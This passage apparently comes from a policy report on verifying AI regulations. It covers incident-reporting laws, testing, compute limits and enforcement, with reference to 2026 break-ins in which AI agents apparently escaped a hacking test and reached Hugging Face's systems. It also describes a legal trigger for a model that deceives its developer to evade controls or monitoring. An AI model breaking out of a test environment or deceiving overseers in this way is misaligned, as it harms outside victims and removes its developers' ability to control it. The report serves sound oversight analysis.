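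Inspections add little unless the inspectors already know which logs to ask for. Monitoring chips and data centres adds almost nothing, because a break-in takes very little computing power. Victims sometimes provide an independent check. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced its breach on July 16, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. But the first two organisations that Anthropic contacted about its own incidents had noticed nothing.

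Employees are therefore especially important for checking compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and anonymous incident reports to a central body as highly feasible within a year. If an agreement is between rival states, whistleblowers might need asylum guarantees and a reporting channel that their government cannot monitor.

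Domestic whistleblowing schemes are simpler, and some already exist. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a confidential tool for people who work with AI developers. California's law has whistleblower protections, but New York dropped them from the final text of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. To a large extent, any reporting rule depends on such sources.

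### Whether companies test what they release

To check compliance with a testing rule, a state has to establish that the test took place, that the company reported the result honestly, and that the model on sale is the one it tested. A developer could test a cautious version and then release a different one. A digital fingerprint computed from the model's parameters helps detect this substitution, because changing any parameter changes the fingerprint. This method works now, but it shows only that two files match. To confirm that a company's servers are running the tested file, an inspector needs access to them.

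The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets EU officials demand access to a model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for the company to learn what the evaluators are looking for, but it also removes one way of noticing that an intruder has taken over an evaluator's account.

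The main secret at risk is the model itself. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, asked for better protection of "model integrity and security" when the rules were in draft. The final rules require outside experts to maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. Few outside experts could keep out a determined intelligence service, so the Commission would be wise to examine the most capable models on the developer's premises where it can.

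The EU may also have too few inspectors. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, only 40 people at the office worked on AI safety. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone.

The EU has so few inspectors that it depends heavily on companies' own records of their tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter whose signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. A whistleblower could reveal a bad result that a company had left out of its records. Data-centre monitoring would help only indirectly, by suggesting that a large training run had finished and there was probably a new model to test.

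A company can also avoid a release test by not releasing the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes secret models used only inside a company as harder to monitor than models already in public use. This problem is growing as companies use AI to build their next models. Requiring tests before extensive internal use would cover these models, but violations would be harder for inspectors to detect.

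### Whether anyone trains above a limit

Developers measure training in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds. California and New York use a figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to define a frontier model, though neither state forbids anyone to exceed it. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, about what an Nvidia H100 might achieve in practice, 100,000 chips would reach a limit set at that figure in 29 days. A site with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months.

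An inspector can therefore rule out some violations just by counting chips. Large sites are hard to hide, because 100,000 of these chips and their cooling use well over 100 megawatts. Satellite images, electricity records and chip sales can help inspectors find them. But a developer could spread the work over several smaller sites, and a state could help by leaving those sites off its declaration.

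The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would require the parties to consolidate covered chips in monitored facilities. Undeclared clusters and the diversion of new chips would be violations, and a party could demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. Scher and colleagues also expect the United States and China to rely on their own intelligence, and hope that people in a secret project would report it because they feared superintelligence. Some researchers plausibly would, but a state that suspected this could choose staff who were unlikely to.

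Counting chips shows only what a site could have done. The same chips that train a model can also run it for users, so a company could disguise a training run as ordinary business. Inspectors could interview staff and compare job logs with power use. But detailed logs might expose the company's training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets, and a rival could use a full list of sites to choose targets for an attack.

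Governments can already count chips at declared sites and look for large undeclared sites, but they cannot yet reliably prove what a rival's chips computed without seeing sensitive details of the work. Researchers are trying to build methods for proving this into chips and data centres, but these methods do not appear ready for a treaty between states that expect each other to cheat.

A computing limit would also need regular revision. As training methods improve, a developer can build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations and stay under the limit.

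### How likely detection has to be

The earlier example of two states shows how good verification needs to be. Suppose that keeping the rule yields 3, undetected cheating yields 4, and detection costs the cheat 2. If the chance of detection is *q*, cheating is worth

4(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 4 − 2*q*

on average. This is below 3 only when *q* is greater than one half. With a 40% chance of detection, cheating is worth 3.2, and with a 60% chance it is worth 2.8.

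Several weak methods can reach that level together. If records, inspections and whistleblowers each had an independent 25% chance of exposing a violation, at least one would succeed 58% of the time (1 − 0.75<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.58). In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because a company that falsifies its records will also prepare its staff for inspectors.

This calculation assumes that detection always leads to punishment. If other states punished only half of the violations they detected, even certain detection would make cheating worth 3, the same as compliance. The calculation also leaves out false accusations. If an honest state had a chance *f* of being wrongly given the same penalty, complying would be worth 3 − 2*f*, and *q* would have to exceed *f* by more than one half for compliance to be worth more than cheating.

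The timing of detection and the gain from cheating matter even more. A secret training run may give a state a lead before anyone detects the run. If that lead made undetected cheating worth 6, a penalty of 2 would not deter anyone, because even a cheat who was certain to be caught would get 4. So states may be most tempted to break limits on training, even though those violations leave the most physical evidence. A company usually gains much less by hiding an incident, so a moderate penalty could deter it.

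### One incident under three laws

In July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since joined them, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how far these laws differ. The hypothetical deadlines below assume that all three regimes had been fully in force and that OpenAI first had reason to believe its agents were responsible on July 16, the day Hugging Face announced the breach.

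| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the break-in count? | Yes, under the voluntary code | Probably not | Probably not |
| When the clock starts | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines, or has grounds to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Time to report | 5 days for a serious cyber breach | 15 days | 72 hours |
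| Deadline if it counts | July 21 | July 31 | July 19 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) define a critical safety incident the same way. The definition has four triggers, three of which require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Nothing made public about the Hugging Face case indicates a danger close to that scale.

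The fourth trigger, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a hacking test, and lawyers could dispute whether their escape involved deceiving OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting the incident was not mandatory. If they are right, New York's faster deadline would have made no difference.

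The European code explicitly counts cyberattacks as serious breaches, but it is voluntary. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Herbosch sits on the expert panel that advises the EU's AI Office. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, so this case did not test what happens when a company stays silent.

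The laws would have overlapped more if the agents had lost control of a hospital system and injured a patient. Both states would count that as an incident, and the developer would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives were still in danger. Under the European code, the developer would have 15 days to report serious harm to health, but only two to report serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. One company could easily have to send different reports to three regulators before it understood what had gone wrong.

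Foreign victims might still receive no warning. California's law lists state bodies and the federal government as possible recipients of its reports, but no foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones, but it isn't required to share them. If an American company's AI agent entered an Indian hospital's systems, the hospital would depend on the company or an official choosing to warn it.

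The American fines also look small. The laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that. A company with annual revenue of €10 billion could face a European fine of up to €300 million. If a company might lose a large contract over an incident, the state fine alone would rarely be enough reason to disclose it, but the risk of damage to its reputation if the story came out might be.

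Congress could narrow the gap by passing the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as having a 72-hour deadline and four triggers, three of which can apply before any harm occurs. The bill would be a better rule for incidents like the one in July, because governments learn most from a failure when they hear of it before anyone is hurt.

### The EU's first enforcement test

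On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model if the company has provided insufficient information or if it is investigating large-scale risks, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. It can then fine the developer. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it sees an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage.

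The EU has not yet fined OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the AI Office judged the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information in October. The requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

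*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission would say only that it had "sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

Whether the Act applies at all is in dispute. It exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Its preamble also says the definition of a general-purpose model should exclude models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities", as quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024). Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over the companies' tests.

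The exemption does not cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes a supposedly sealed test. The Commission could argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached Hugging Face. That argument is weak because the Act describes real-world testing as something a developer does to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend the escape.

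A better argument starts from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, which OpenAI's agents used as well as an unreleased one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by then, OpenAI already had a duty to assess and reduce the model's risks, and the exemption would not obviously cancel that duty just because a failure happened during a test. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument would not cover an incident that involved only unreleased models.

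If the lawyers who favour a wide exemption are right, a developer would have the fewest obligations under EU law while a model was newest and least understood. Both companies signed the code of practice, which covers risks and incidents throughout development, but the Commission can fine them only for breaching the Act. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to update the law. A narrow change covering tests that affect outside systems would close the most obvious gap without affecting ordinary research.

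### Models that anyone can download

Many rules on frontier AI depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, it could not have switched off every copy to obey the June order, or installed its new filter for everyone. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

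Open weights also weaken incident reporting. The developer normally has no record of what people do with their copies of the model, so it may never discover an incident it would have to report. People who modify the model may not have to report incidents themselves. The California and New York laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or plans to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a frontier model. A small group that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model would fall far below that threshold.

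Rules that apply before publication can still work. Both state laws count making a model available for "use, modification, copying" as deployment, which appears to include publishing its parameters. The developer must therefore publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments. Neither law requires the model to pass a test. A compulsory test would be more useful for open-weight models than for others, because a government's only good chance to stop them is before release. The EU would also need to use its emergency power before the first download for it to have much effect.

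Once a model has been published, governments have to regulate people other than its developer. They could require platforms to remove the most dangerous models, and cloud companies to check who is renting enough chips to run them. These measures would slow down ordinary users and careless criminals, but not a foreign state with its own data centres. Governments can also protect the likely targets by repairing software faster or requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. These defences work whichever country the model came from.

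None of this justifies treating every open-weight model as a threat. Most are well behind the frontier, and they matter to countries that want AI sovereignty. A workable rule would restrict publication only of models that test above a set level of danger. It would do little unless it covered China, since Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models.

### Whether states could accept each other's tests

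Microsoft's proposal that countries accept each other's test results has a partial precedent in American state law. For incident reports, California and New York may each accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict as their own, though New York still receives a copy of every report. A company that breaks the federal rule also breaks the state law. The model is sensible, but it covers only federal rules, so a report to the EU would not count.

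Extending the idea to Europe would be difficult because the rules differ on deadlines and, even more, on what counts as an incident. The European code gives companies five days to report cyber breaches and ten days to report deaths, while California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours. Regulators could resolve the difference in deadlines by using a common form and the shortest deadline, and letting companies send details later. They would still have to agree on a definition of an incident.

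Chemical safety offers a precedent for recognising foreign tests. Since 1981, members of the OECD have accepted each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratories followed agreed methods. India, which is not a member, later joined the system. Each government still decides whether to allow a chemical. AI regulators could likewise accept another institute's evidence and still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

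The chemical system depends on common test methods and regular laboratory inspections, and frontier AI has only the beginnings of either. Because institutes can get different scores from the same model, regulators would have to exchange test settings and sample answers as well as results. In tests of a model's knowledge of weapons, the answers may be too dangerous to share outside a small group of allies.

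Recognition also can't make voluntary testing mandatory. Britain and the United States test models only with developers' consent, so the EU could use their results as evidence but could not rely on them to test every model. The EU can compel access but has fewer specialists than it needs. Britain and the EU could both benefit from exchanging British expertise for European legal access, provided Britain protected developers' secrets as well as the EU does.

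National security law could block even that. If Washington imposed controls like those of June while the Commission was demanding a model's parameters, an American company could be fined in Europe for refusing and penalized at home for complying. Chinese developers might face the same conflict if Beijing restricted a model that European officials wanted to inspect.

Governments would have to settle this before a crisis, for example by exempting approved foreign regulators from export controls under strict security conditions. Washington might exempt British regulators but would be much less likely to exempt an institute in Beijing, and China would probably refuse American inspectors. Mutual recognition is therefore realistic between friendly countries. The United States and China could more easily agree on what counts as a serious incident and promise to report one, because neither step requires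 handing over a model.
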